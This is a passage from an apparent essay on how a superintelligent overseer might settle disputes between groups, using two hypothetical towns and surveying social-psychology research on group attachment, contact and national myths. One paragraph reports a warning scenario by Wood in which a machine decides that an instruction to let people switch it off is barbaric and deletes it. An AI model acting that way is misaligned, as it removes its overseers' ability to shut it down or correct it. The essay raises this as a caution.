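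An overseer would also make ordinary payment nearly worthless, because both towns would already have all the goods they needed. Hill would have to offer something that only Hill could give, such as an apology for the massacre or a promise to stop singing about the forty dead. This might work better than money anyway, because people often take an offer of cash for something sacred as an insult and become less willing to compromise.

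**Dividing or copying the shrine** avoids asking either town to give it up. Jews and Muslims both revere a site in Hebron as the tomb of Abraham. After a Jewish settler shot dead 29 Muslims praying there in 1994, Israel divided the building between the two faiths and gave each sole use of the whole building on ten days a year. Both have kept praying there under heavy guard, and many on each side resent the other's share. An overseer could supply better guards, but keeping order wouldn't by itself end the resentment.

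The overseer could also build a second shrine, identical down to the last atom. But the towns want the place where the prophet was buried or rose to heaven, and neither event happened at the copy. Several churches and at least one mosque have claimed to have the head of John the Baptist, and pilgrims can visit all of them because each site can believe that its own head is the real one. The overseer would know which shrine was the original, and would have to either keep that secret from both towns or tell one of them that its people had been praying in a replica.

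| Procedure | Hill gets | Vale gets | What remains unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, with Hill larger | The shrine to itself | Nothing | Vale's wish to worship there |
| Blocking rule, with both towns visiting now | Access | Access | Each town's wish to exclude the other |
| Bargaining, if Vale starts with a right to enter | The shrine to itself, at a price | Payment it prefers to entry | The wishes of Vale people who would never sell |
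| Division by days | The shrine on its own days | The shrine on its own days | Each town's wish to exclude the other for good |
| An exact copy | One of the two buildings | The other building | One town's wish for the original place |

Division by days seems the best of these options when two neighbouring towns both still want to pray, because it lets each do so without satisfying either one's demands against the other.

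No procedure could satisfy some claims. The two towns can't both have sole possession of the same spot, or both be the only victim of the massacre. If Hill wants Vale to convert freely, the overseer can't arrange it, because a conversion it had arranged wouldn't be free in the sense Hill cares about. An overseer can satisfy the wish to humble an enemy only by making somebody miserable, because the enemy has to really feel humbled. Letting Hill falsely believe that Vale had been humbled wouldn't fulfill that wish.

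### When the victims are a group's own members

Claims on outsiders are easier to judge than harm within a community, where telling people to keep their customs to themselves doesn't solve the problem. Wood (2024), in *Superintelligence and ethics*, imagines an anthropologist named Eve who lives among an isolated people called the Humanos. They have their own rules about food and marriage, and they sacrifice several boys and girls every spring. This year they tell Eve to offer her own son. Wood expects her to decide that their moral code, whatever purpose it once served, has no authority over her. She may even call the police, over the elders' protests that they know better.

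The demand for Eve's son is a claim on an outsider, and almost any set of framework rules would forbid it. But it would be odd for Eve to object only to that, because the children of the Humanos don't want to die either, and they are too young to leave. In Dworkin's terms, the elders' wish to sacrifice them is an external preference, since the elders are deciding about other people's lives. It makes little difference that the elders and the children belong to the same people and share a language.

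Wood tells the story as a warning about superintelligence. A machine might look at human morality as Eve looks at the customs of the Humanos, and notice that people praise honesty but tell white lies, or condemn violence but fight just wars. In his version, the machine also finds an instruction to let people switch it off, decides that the instruction is barbaric, and deletes it.

Eve could give two reasons for intervening, and an overseer that copied her should be careful which one it adopts. The first is that the Humanos know no physics or biology, so their moral views don't deserve much weight. By that standard, nobody's moral views would deserve much weight from a superintelligence. The second is that the Humanos are killing children, which justifies stopping the sacrifice but gives her no reason to interfere with their diet or weddings.

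Harder cases fall between the sacrifice and the weddings. Parents in some faiths have their infant sons circumcised. Others make children fast, or teach their daughters that God wants them to obey their husbands. None of these is like killing a child, but in each, an adult decides something important for someone who can't yet agree to it. The same is true of every other way of raising a child, so an overseer that stopped everything a child might later regret would have to take over raising children entirely. It would do better to step in only against serious and lasting damage, and accept that people will disagree about what counts as serious.

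### Fanatics

Procedures like division and bargaining depend on people being willing to compromise. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is about fanatics, who refuse to. It describes them as absolutely certain that they are right, dividing humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willing to use any means, including extreme violence. By its count, fanatics were a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The essay notes that many of its classifications are judgment calls and that no single cause explains an atrocity.

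Fanatics are most dangerous when they have all three traits. A Nazi who was unsure of his views might change his mind, and a man who hated Vale but refused to use violence would do it little harm. Strong conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King's views were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

The essay reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. To count as strongly in favour of it, respondents had to agree that people should create hell if it didn't exist, choose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The survey covered at least six countries,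 so the average sample was at most about 180 people per country. Answering a question about hell also has no consequences, and some of these people would surely hesitate if they had the power to create it. Still, the result is hard to dismiss as careless clicking, because respondents had to give all three answers to be counted.

The more worrying claim for an overseer is that some fanatics might keep their values even after ideal reflection. If so, CEV couldn't count on knowledge and clear thinking to remove those values. Its blocking rule would help, because a minority that wanted to build a hell would face overwhelming opposition. But the rule also gives extra weight to strong, clear preferences, which would help the fanatics block changes they opposed. They might prevent a mild and generally popular reform because it would spare people they thought should suffer.

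Fanatics are also bad at trading, since they regard compromise over sacred things as betrayal. The essay calls their preferences "fussy" because they may object to almost any way of arranging the world, including those where huge numbers of people flourish. An ordinary Hill man can live with Vale's existence if Vale stays on its side of the ridge, but no division of the land or the calendar will satisfy a fanatic who can't accept that Vale exists. The overseer can only stop him from acting on his views. This will leave him unhappy, which is a real harm, but a much smaller one than his victims would suffer.

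It would be a mistake to treat whole peoples this way because some of their members are fanatics. The essay notes that followers of such movements are often ordinary people looking for meaning or conforming, and that many can reform. An overseer that treated every demand on outsiders as fanaticism would have to include most missionary religions and many expressions of patriotism.

### When the demand is the identity

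Some groups would object that an overseer can't remove their demands and leave the rest of their identity alone. Whether a group is right depends partly on what else it does. Much of Jewish religious life centered on sacrifice at the Temple in Jerusalem until the Romans destroyed the Temple in the year 70, and the rabbis then built a religious life around prayer and study. The Knights of Malta spent centuries fighting Muslims at sea and now run ambulances and clinics. Jehovah's Witnesses believe their faith forbids blood transfusions, and they still number in the millions even though courts in many countries order transfusions for their children.

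These groups had other things to do, but a hypothetical Hill Society for the Expulsion of Vale meets only to plan the expulsion. If the overseer made the expulsion impossible, the members could disband or keep meeting for dinner, but the society would have lost its defining purpose. An overseer needn't regret this much, since the members would still have their town, their faith and each other.

The difficult cases are identities in which the demand on outsiders is important but is not the whole identity. Suppose Hill's creed teaches that the prophet chose Hill alone to guard his bones. Sharing the shrine with Vale would then contradict something Hill people say in their prayers every morning. They would still have their bread, but they believe they are on the ridge to guard the bones.

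Much depends on how far the suppression goes. The overseer might stop Hill from locking the gate but let its people teach that Vale has no business being there. Many faiths live with claims they can't enforce and leave it to God to enforce them later, and Hill's priests could do the same. If the overseer also forbade them to teach the claim, or worked on their children until nobody believed it, it would be deliberately ending that part of Hill's identity. That would require a much stronger reason than keeping a gate open does, such as good evidence that the teaching would otherwise get someone killed. Such evidence would be hard to find if the overseer could stop any bullet.

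The loss would be worse because it would be permanent. Hill's people may have put up with Vale's visitors for centuries because they thought their turn would come. An overseer that nobody could defeat would end any hope of bringing that about by human effort, and some of them would feel this as the end of Hill. Vale's people, who have also been waiting for their turn, would lose the same hope.

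## Whether knowledge and contact weaken group attachments

The quarrel over the shrine would be easier to settle if learning more made Hill and Vale dislike each other less. Yudkowsky's hopes for extrapolated volition partly depend on this. Pessimists expect a similar effect and fear it, because a Hill woman who understands the world better may also care less about being from Hill. Nobody can test this with a superintelligence, but psychologists, economists and anthropologists have studied it on a smaller scale for about seventy years.

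Researchers have mostly studied hostility, meaning how people feel about outsiders and treat them. Attachment is how much people care about their own group, shown by whether they keep its festivals, teach their children its dialect and mind when someone insults their town. The two can change separately. A man who makes friends in a rival town could love his own as much as before, or he could lose interest in both. Either result would please someone who wants peace between the towns, but only the first would please someone who wants his town's identity to last.

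Some common measures don't distinguish hostility from attachment. If a man with £10 gives £6 to a stranger from Hill and £4 to a stranger from Vale, he may be fond of Hill or dislike Vale.

### How little it takes to form a group

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist who lost most of his family in the Holocaust, wanted to know what a group needs before its members will favour one another. Around 1970 he and his colleagues asked schoolboys in Bristol to guess how many dots were on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each boy privately that his answers had put him in a particular group, though they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy divided money between two others, knowing only which groups they belonged to, and couldn't give himself anything.

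*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reported that boys favoured their own group even when the groups meant nothing. According to Otten's *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact* (2016), the researchers had planned to start with such groups and add features until favouritism appeared, but it appeared at the start. The boys also cared a lot about fairness. In some cases, though, they cared more about beating the other group than about getting the most for their own, which is like choosing 11 points for one's own side and 9 for the other over 12 and 11.

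Otten adds that people in such groups favour their own mainly when they hand out good things. Membership of a trivial group has no reliable effect when they hand out punishments or unpleasant descriptions. If so, people form attachments almost instantly but need some further reason to be hostile. However, the evidence for this difference is mixed. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, Pechar and Kranton's 2017 review of experiments since 1970, found only a few studies that confirmed it and others that didn't, according to Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas in *Minimal Group Effect*.

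More knowledge wouldn't obviously end this favouritism. In some versions, the experimenters openly assign people to groups by tossing a coin, so everyone knows the groups are arbitrary, and people still favour their own. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, removed the groups. In seven experiments with more than 1,400 people, each participant judged a quantity, chose a painting or flipped a coin, and then gave money to one other person, knowing only that person's result in the same task. People gave 43.1% more to someone whose result matched theirs. Some of what looks like loyalty to a group may therefore be a simpler liking for people who resemble us, even if the resemblance is only the result of a coin flip.

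The strength of group favouritism varies. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found it in all 20 countries covered, but more in some than in others. Pechar and Kranton found the strongest evidence for the effect of norms. People discriminate more after an experimenter reminds them of loyalty or competition, and less after a reminder about equality. An overseer that could influence which norms people had in mind could therefore substantially raise or lower favouritism.

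It is uncertain how much these experiments can explain about nations and faiths. Straka, Jordan and Osornio (2025) found no relation between children's bias towards a trivial group and their racial preferences. Simon and Gutsell (2019), however, in *Effects of Minimal Grouping On Implicit Prejudice, Infrahumanization, and Neural Processing*, cite a growing number of studies in which sorting people into new, meaningless groups overcame the usual effects of race. A Hill boy and a Vale boy might well forget their towns for an afternoon if someone put them both in the Klee group. But its members would have no shared dead to remember, and nobody has kept such a group going for ten years to see whether it could compete with an old one.

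### What happened at Robbers Cave

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif thought that groups become hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have. At his 1954 summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma, two groups of 11 boys, the Rattlers and the Eagles, raided each other after a series of contests. His team then gave the boys problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a truck that wouldn't start.

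Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961), in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, reported that the two groups became friendly after facing shared problems. Beforehand, more than 90% of the friends that boys named came from their own group. Afterwards, the share was about 64% among the Rattlers and 77% among the Eagles. Most of the hostility had gone, but the boys still mostly preferred their own group.

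Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* argues that in Sherif's Robbers Cave experiment, dividing the boys was enough to make them hostile, since they began insulting each other before the contests started. Sherif's other camps make this hard to accept. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) describes a 1953 camp where the boys made friends during the first days and resented it when the staff split them up. Staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. When a winning team congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, a senior counsellor called them soft. One boy then found a notebook of observations, which confirmed a rumour that the adults expected them to fight. Sherif wrote the study off as a failure.

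For Robbers Cave, his student O. J. Harvey picked athletic boys because he thought they would be more competitive. The staff inflated scores to keep the rivalry going, supplied the matches used to burn a flag, and let the Eagles win the tournament because some of them were homesick and might have left. The two camps differed in too many ways to show what caused the fighting at Robbers Cave. But the boys at the other camp, who didn't fight, had known each other before they became rivals, while adults helped the Robbers Cave boys fight. Adults have helped keep the rivalry between Hill and Vale going in a similar way for two centuries.

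The boys' attachment to their groups took less arranging. Perry reports that two former Rattlers met 59 years later. They remembered little about the camp, but both vividly recalled the day a man in their canoe shot two snakes that were fighting over a frog, which is how the group got its name.

### What contact does to hostility

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice, at least when their members have equal status, share goals, cooperate, and have the authorities' support. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People with more contact were less prejudiced in 94% of the samples. The link was stronger under Allport's conditions, but contact usually went with lower prejudice even without them.

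The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21. This means that roughly 60% of the half of a population with more contact fall in the less prejudiced half, compared with 40% of those with less contact. The difference is real, but too small to expect that acquaintance alone would end the quarrel over the shrine.

Most of these studies were surveys, so some of the correlation may exist because tolerant people seek out foreigners. Pettigrew and Tropp answered that the minority of true experiments in their collection found larger effects. In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green (2019) counted only studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. They found 27. The average effect was still favourable, at about 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th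 percentile of prejudice to about the 35th. The effects on racial and ethnic prejudice were considerably weaker, and none of the 27 studies tested whether contact reduced such prejudice in people over 25.

Later work has lowered expectations further. Paluck and other colleagues reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice in 2021 and found that larger studies tended to report smaller effects, a sign that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Nikhil Sengupta and colleagues (2023) followed white New Zealanders for seven years. Those who had more contact with Māori supported Māori causes more, but an increase in a person's contact didn't reliably lead to more support.

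Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) ran an experiment close to the case of Hill and Vale. They recruited 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots, and offered some of them a 16-week computer course in either mixed or single-religion classes. The mixed classes didn't reduce the prejudice the men expressed against the other religion, but when dividing money, men from mixed classes discriminated less against its members than men from single-religion classes did. A comparison with men who took no course showed that this gap arose mainly because the single-religion classes made their students discriminate more. This shows a danger in spending one's days only among one's own people, as the islands of Alexander's archipelago would encourage people to do.

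Contact can also make groups friendlier without making them treat each other more fairly. Tamar Saguy and colleagues (2009) gave one of two laboratory groups the power to distribute rewards, and had the groups talk beforehand either about what they had in common or about how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, members of the weaker group expected fair treatment, but the stronger group favoured itself as much as before. Vale, the smaller town, might therefore have reason to be careful about expecting fair treatment after a friendly meeting.

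### What contact does to attachment

There is much less evidence on whether people who mix with outsiders become less attached to their own group. Pettigrew thought they might, through a process he called deprovincialization, in which people who know other ways of living stop seeing their own as the only sensible one. Maykel Verkuyten, Jochem Thijs and Hidde Bekhuis (2010) found signs of it in surveys of native Dutch people. Those who had more contact with ethnic minorities were more in favour of a multicultural society, and those who favoured one felt less attached to the native Dutch as a group. These are correlations, and people who already felt less attached may have been more willing to make friends from ethnic minorities.

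Contact may also move attachment to a larger group. Sijilmassi, Safra and Baumard, in *‘Our Roots Run Deep’*, cite a study of Spanish conscripts who were assigned by lottery to serve either in their own region or elsewhere. Men from regions with a weak Spanish identity, such as the Basque Country and Catalonia, identified more as Spanish if they had served outside their region. This needn't have weakened their regional identity, since someone can be both Basque and Spanish.

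An Indonesian resettlement programme gives better evidence of loss. The government moved about two million people from Java and Bali to new villages on other islands, mostly in the 1980s, and the ethnic mix of each village was largely accidental. Samuel Bazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Unity in Diversity?*, compared the villages decades later. In villages with many small groups, more people spoke the national language at home and married across ethnic lines than in villages with a few large groups, where ethnic attachments stayed stronger. A language that parents no longer speak at home probably won't outlast their children, so integration in the most mixed villages also weakened the cultures people had brought with them. Hill and Vale look more like the groups in the less mixed villages, because there are only two of them and each is large enough to manage without the other.

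### Schooling, wealth and religion

The best-known argument that security weakens an identity is about religion. In *Sacred and Secular* (2004), Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart used surveys from nearly 80 societies to argue that people rely on religion when hunger, disease and violence threaten them, and that religion matters less to people who grow up safe. In agrarian societies, 64% of people called religion very important, compared with 34% in industrial societies and 20% in the richest, post-industrial ones. An overseer would make everyone safer than the richest Danes are now.

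The pattern has exceptions, and researchers dispute its cause. Americans are rich but unusually religious, which Norris and Inglehart attribute to a thin welfare state that leaves many of them insecure. Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson (2018) found that during the twentieth century countries tended to become secular before they became rich, so wealth can't have been the original cause of secularization. But danger seems to bring some people back to religion. After an earthquake struck Christchurch in 2011, Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia found that faith had grown among affected New Zealanders while it declined in the rest of the country.

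Most of the world's people still have a religion. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2025 that the share was 75.8% in 2020, less than one percentage point lower than in 2010. About three adults gave up a childhood religion for each one who was raised without a religion and later joined one, but births made up for most of this loss. In the United States, the share of adults who call themselves Christian fell from 78% in 2007 to 62% in 2023–24, though most of the fall came before 2020 and the share has been fairly stable since.

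To separate the effect of schooling from that of family background, Daniel Hungerman (2014) used Canadian laws that forced some teenagers to stay at school longer than others born a few years earlier. An extra year of school made people about 4 percentage points less likely to have any religion later in life. This is among the best evidence that education weakens a group attachment, though the study can't show whether the pupils learned something that undermined their faith or met more people outside it.

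Educated people who remain religious are still committed. Pew reported in 2017 that among American Christians, college graduates went to church every week slightly more often than people who had finished only high school. People can also give up a religion's beliefs and still identify with the group. In a 2020 Pew survey, about a quarter of American Jews believed in the God of the Bible, but three-quarters said being Jewish was at least somewhat important to them.

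Studies disagree about whether schooling reduces hostility to immigrants. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall (2019) studied reforms that raised the school-leaving age in five Western European countries, and found that people who had to stay longer were less opposed to immigration many years later. Bram Lancee and Oriane Sarrasin (2015) followed young people in Switzerland through their education and saw little change in their attitudes to immigrants. Those who were more tolerant had already been so when they were younger. Both results could be right if the extra schooling reduced opposition through the jobs and neighbours it led to.

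### Facts that don't change sides

A better-informed person may simply be better at defending his group. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), with 1,111 American adults. Some had to judge from a table of results whether a skin cream worked. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, since 75% of users improved compared with 84% of the others, but a hasty reader sees that 223 is the biggest number and concludes that the cream worked. People who were good with numbers got the right answer more often.

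Other participants saw similar numbers presented as a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. They did better when the right answer suited their politics. A welcome answer raised the chance of getting it right by about 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers, and by about 45 points among the most skilled. Kahan argues that a person's view on guns has no effect on the law but a large effect on whether his friends still like him, so he uses his skill to stay on good terms with them.

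Later research casts doubt on the most striking part of this result. Michael Nicholas Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between skill with numbers and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. Some of what Kahan saw also has an innocent explanation. A person who has read ten studies on gun control may sensibly check an eleventh more carefully if it contradicts them. In that case, the disagreement comes from what people already believe, and better information could eventually end it.

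Facts can reduce hostility when the hostility rests on a mistake about the other side. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found that Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated how many of their opponents would support political violence. When participants learned the true figure, their own support for violence fell, and it was still lower about a month later. If the people of Hill think half the people of Vale want to burn Hill down, when only two do, an overseer could do some good by publishing the true figure.

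Facts seem to affect loyalty less. In 2016 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed some Americans corrections of Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before. A Hill man might similarly accept that his ancestors murdered the forty pilgrims and still support his team.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that conversation can change a firm belief. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a model now far behind the best, then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop persisted two months later. A fact-checker examined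 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading. The effect also appeared in people who said the theory was important to how they saw the world.

Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that an AI's arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. In a 2026 study, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at spreading the theories. So an honest persuader has some advantage when the facts are on its side.

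This result supports the view that people hold many of their convictions because they haven't seen the evidence against them. It is weaker evidence about group identities, because giving up a group's belief can also affect a person's family relationships. Someone who stops thinking that the moon landing was a hoax may lose some online friends, but a Hill woman who stopped believing in the prophet's bones would have to decide what to say at family events such as her sister's wedding.

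### Boundaries that outlast differences

If knowledge and shared advice made Hill and Vale live alike, they might still remain separate groups. The anthropologist Fredrik Barth argued in *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries* (1969) that the boundary between members and outsiders sustains an ethnic group, even though the customs inside it can change almost completely. People can even cross the boundary without erasing it. Pathans who moved south and joined Baluch tribes became Baluch, but the two groups remained distinct.

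In the same book Harald Eidheim described a fjord in northern Norway where the Sami, an indigenous people, dressed, worked and furnished their houses much like their Norwegian neighbours. They spoke Norwegian in public and Sami at home. Many were ashamed of being Sami and tried hard to pass as Norwegian, yet everybody knew who was who. The Sami identity had survived even though few visible differences in custom remained.

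Barth's cases suggest that peoples can remain distinct after they come to live the same way. But the boundaries he studied still affected whom a person could marry, trade with or ask for protection, so his cases don't show that a boundary would survive once nothing depended on it. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gives examples of groups that did dissolve, such as Irish-Americans, who have largely merged with the people around them. Some deaf people told him that most of their friends and social life came through deaf culture. He expects that if all deaf people became able to hear, they would gradually drift apart, however much they wanted to stay together.

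### Stories that recruit allies

Nations and ethnic groups usually claim a long past, and Sijilmassi and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation of why people care about it. Support is scarce because time and money spent on one ally can't go to another. People therefore look for partners whose fortunes are tied to theirs and who would be hard to replace, and a long record of working together is a good sign of both. People see a group as the same over the centuries, so they treat its ancient record as evidence about its members today. Anyone who wants support can exploit this by telling people how much they have been through together.

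On this account, the stories don't have to be true, only believable enough to convince a wary listener. Tellers should need them most when asking a lot of their listeners, above all in war. For instance, Chinese nationalists promoted a shared ancient past when Japan threatened Manchuria. The stories should also become more common when a group is losing members to an attractive alternative. Dutch people who read about the Netherlands dissolving into a wider European union expressed a stronger belief in the nation's ancient continuity. Much of the evidence consists of cases that fit the account. Sijilmassi and colleagues base their claim that such stories matter less among small bands of foragers partly on what two anthropologists told them, and they ask for systematic data.

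They also think that the stories mostly follow from people's loyalties and seldom change them. Ukrainians under attack by Russian troops are unlikely to be moved by Vladimir Putin's essay on how the two nations are one people. If this is right, the truth about the massacre would do less to end the rivalry than an optimist hopes. Hill and Vale each tell the version that suits their quarrel, and if they learned that both versions were wrong, they might find another grievance to sing about. They would have much less use for the songs if they stopped being rivals.

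An overseer that prevented war and met everybody's needs would remove the need for allies, and with it the biggest reason to ask people for sacrifices. The account therefore predicts fewer stories and less interest in them. But the overseer would also let everyone leave their group freely and give them attractive alternatives, and the account predicts that groups losing members will insist more loudly on their separate past. Local leaders among the Basques and the Fang of Gabon did this when their groups were merging with others or breaking up. The most likely sequence may be that group attachment revives among people who can see their town emptying, then declines among their grandchildren, who have never needed it.

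Some kinds of support would stay scarce. An overseer can't make more than one person mayor of Hill, and people would still compete for friends, husbands and an audience, though they might not need a thousand years of history to do it. Sijilmassi and colleagues expect people in small groups to judge one another directly, and tales of a common past to matter mostly where members will never meet. By this reasoning, choirs and clubs would do better under an overseer than nations would. The stories could still last a long time out of habit, since people will tell them as long as they think they work.

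In *Three Wishes for the World*, the anthropologist Whitehouse (2013) distinguishes ordinary identification with a group, which people learn through routine rituals such as weekly worship, from "fusion", a stronger attachment in which an attack on the group feels like an attack on oneself. He thinks fusion comes largely from suffering together. He and his colleagues surveyed people in Misrata, Libya, after the city's 2011 siege and found that those most distressed by the fighting were the most fused. Threats strengthen fused members' commitment, whereas people who only identify with a group tend to lose interest when its status falls.

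An overseer that ended sieges would leave fewer people fused with their group, and probably fewer willing to kill for it. Routine worship could continue, but it would create a weaker attachment. Whitehouse notes that fusion can also come from painful initiations, or from a story powerful enough to make people feel they share a suffering they never went through, as Christians do with the crucifixion. The songs about the forty dead may do this for Hill and Vale. An overseer that persuaded the towns to drop the songs for the sake of peace could weaken love of the town along with hatred of the neighbours, which is what defenders of group belonging most want to avoid.

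### From ordinary learning to vastly greater understanding

All these studies compare people who differ only slightly. An extra year of school, four months in a mixed class or three rounds with a chatbot is a tiny change compared with those Yudkowsky's machine would make in its models of people. Extrapolating the results linearly soon gives absurd predictions. If each year of education makes people 4 percentage points less likely to have a religion, then 25 more years would leave nobody with one, yet some very educated people, such as professors of theology, are religious.

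The most learned living people are a slightly better guide. Edward Larson and Larry Witham found in 1998 that only 7% of the members of America's National Academy of Sciences who answered their survey believed in a personal God, far below the share of Americans overall. Part of this gap may exist because unbelievers are more likely to become eminent scientists. Still, it suggests that great knowledge could well undermine beliefs like Hill's and Vale's about the prophet. Knowledge seems to do less to weaken partiality. Physicists have worked on bombs for both sides of most recent wars, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) found that professors of ethics behaved no better on the whole than other professors.

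Greater understanding would also include self-knowledge that no participant in these experiments had. A person might see exactly when he was favouring someone because a coin toss had put them in the same group, or when he doubted a study because he feared his friends' disapproval. If he disliked what he saw, he could correct for it far better than a volunteer who has just heard a lecture on bias. Hostility based on error is therefore more likely to fade in wiser people than the modest results of contact programmes suggest. Attachment might not fade, because people can know where a loyalty came from and still want it, as many football supporters do.

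The effect would also depend on whether everyone learned the truth at once. The partisans Kahan studied had friends who would think less of them for changing their minds, and a Hill woman who learned the truth alone would have the same problem. If all of Hill learned it in the same week, nobody would have to be the first to change their mind. No experiment has changed what a whole people knows without also changing other parts of its members' lives, so the evidence can't show whether the town would then give up the creed, reinterpret it, or agree to avoid the subject.

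## What an identity is worth once its founding beliefs are known to be false

The people of Hill might keep their identity after learning that its founding beliefs were false, but this alone wouldn't show that the identity was still worth having, because people keep plenty of things out of habit. Much depends on whether a false belief was the whole reason for a practice or only the reason people gave, when asked, for something they would have done anyway.

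### Nations and their myths

Historians have long corrected national histories, and the nations have survived. But Ernest Renan thought such corrections dangerous. In *What is a Nation?*, a lecture he gave at the Sorbonne in 1882, he called forgetting, and even historical error, essential to the creation of a nation. Nations begin in violence, he argued, and a historian who uncovers it may set the descendants against each other. Northern and southern France became one country through nearly a century of terror, and Renan thought it mattered that the French had forgotten this, as well as St Bartholomew's Day in 1572, when Catholics began killing Protestants by the thousand.

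Yet Benedict Anderson, a scholar of nationalism, noticed that Renan didn't explain to his audience what had happened on St Bartholomew's Day, because they all knew. They had forgotten it only in the sense that they no longer thought of the killers and the dead as two peoples, one of them their own. An overseer could teach everyone the facts without disturbing this kind of forgetting. Hill and Vale have the reverse problem, since at least one of them has the facts wrong and both are as upset as if the events had happened last week.

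Renan also thought a nation needed both memories and a people who wanted to go on living together. He called this wish a daily plebiscite, and historians can't refute it. He warned against basing a nation on descent because scholars keep changing their minds about it. They might tell a patriot who had shed his blood as a Celt that he was really a German, and ten years later tell him he was a Slav. Renan thought people love their nation in proportion to what they have sacrificed and suffered for it. If so, a people who really did suffer together still have a reason to love their nation after many details of its history have been corrected.

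Germany has since built a memorial to the murdered Jews of Europe in the middle of Berlin, and its schools teach children what their country did. Renan might have thought this reckless. Some Germans on the far right resent the memorial, but the country has held together, and many Germans take some pride in having faced its past.

The philosopher David Miller accepts that national identities contain myths and defends them anyway. *In Defence of Nationality* argues that these identities maintain solidarity in large societies where most people are strangers. In his book *On Nationality* (1995), Miller adds that it may not be rational to discard a false belief if it does a lot to support valuable relations between people. Myths can encourage people to imitate their ancestors' virtues and reassure them that their community has a long history.

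Both uses seem to require that people believe the myths. Abizadeh (2004), in *Historical Truth, National Myths and Liberal Democracy*, separates myths that work only if people think they are true from those that people can enjoy as stories. Many Jews and Christians, for example, don't think that every story in the Bible happened but still find them inspiring. The United States annexed Hawaii by force, but the belief that Hawaii joined voluntarily helps to justify American rule there, and the story couldn't do that if everyone knew it was false.

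Miller hoped that open debate would keep national myths honest. Abizadeh replies that people can't openly debate which falsehoods would be useful to believe, because nobody will believe a claim about the past after hearing that somebody chose it for its usefulness. The myth works only if a few people know the truth and hide it from the rest. In 2002, for example, the Pentagon planned an office that would plant stories in foreign newspapers. It closed the office within about a week of reports that some of the stories might be false, because the office could no longer do its job.

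People might still vote to deceive their own descendants. Abizadeh imagines a country that has just won a war and then learns that many members of its minority had betrayed the others under threat of death. Everyone agrees that the country would be happier without the memory, so they vote to fake the records and lock up the evidence. An overseer could do this far better for Hill and Vale. But the grandchildren would have had no vote, and nobody can be sure that the false history will serve their interests. The deception also works only if they never learn the truth, so it cannot justify a myth that everybody already knows is false.

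Debts to the past have a similar weakness, because they depend on what people actually did. Suppose Hill's children are taught that they owe the town their loyalty because its founders half starved while building the terraces. If the founders in fact made prisoners build them, nobody owes the founders anything for that work, and Hill may owe something to the prisoners' descendants.

Some myths keep much more of their value once people know they are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* distinguishes pure myths, such as the tale that a Trojan called Brutus founded Britain, from partial myths, which embellish real events. Nobody rang the Liberty Bell in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776, but Americans who know this can still enjoy the story, because the revolution happened and mattered. A partial myth can also hide facts its listeners need to know. Americans like to remember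 a united people rising against the British, but many Black Americans fought on the British side, and their descendants have little reason to like that version.

Knowing everything about a town's past would not settle which history the town should tell. Even an overseer with a record of every event would have to leave nearly all of them out of any history. Abizadeh takes this point from the philosopher Arthur Danto, who held that a narrative needs a sense of what is important, and that this depends on the interests of the people telling it. What is important also depends on later events, since nobody in 1618 could have said that the Thirty Years' War had begun.

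Omissions can still deceive. In one of Abizadeh's examples, three people sign a contract, and two of them fall in love. The story of their romance can leave out the third person, but a lawyer who used it to persuade a court that only two people had signed would be lying. Likewise, Hill can leave Vale out of the story of its bread, but leaving Vale out of the story of the shrine would be deceptive.

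The two philosophers hold fairly similar views on this. Miller, in *The Coherence of Liberal Nationalism*, says that people are always renegotiating their national identities, with new heroes and villains, and wants everyone to take part as equals. His defence works well for a history that people build by choosing among true facts, but it fails for myths that depend on deceiving someone.

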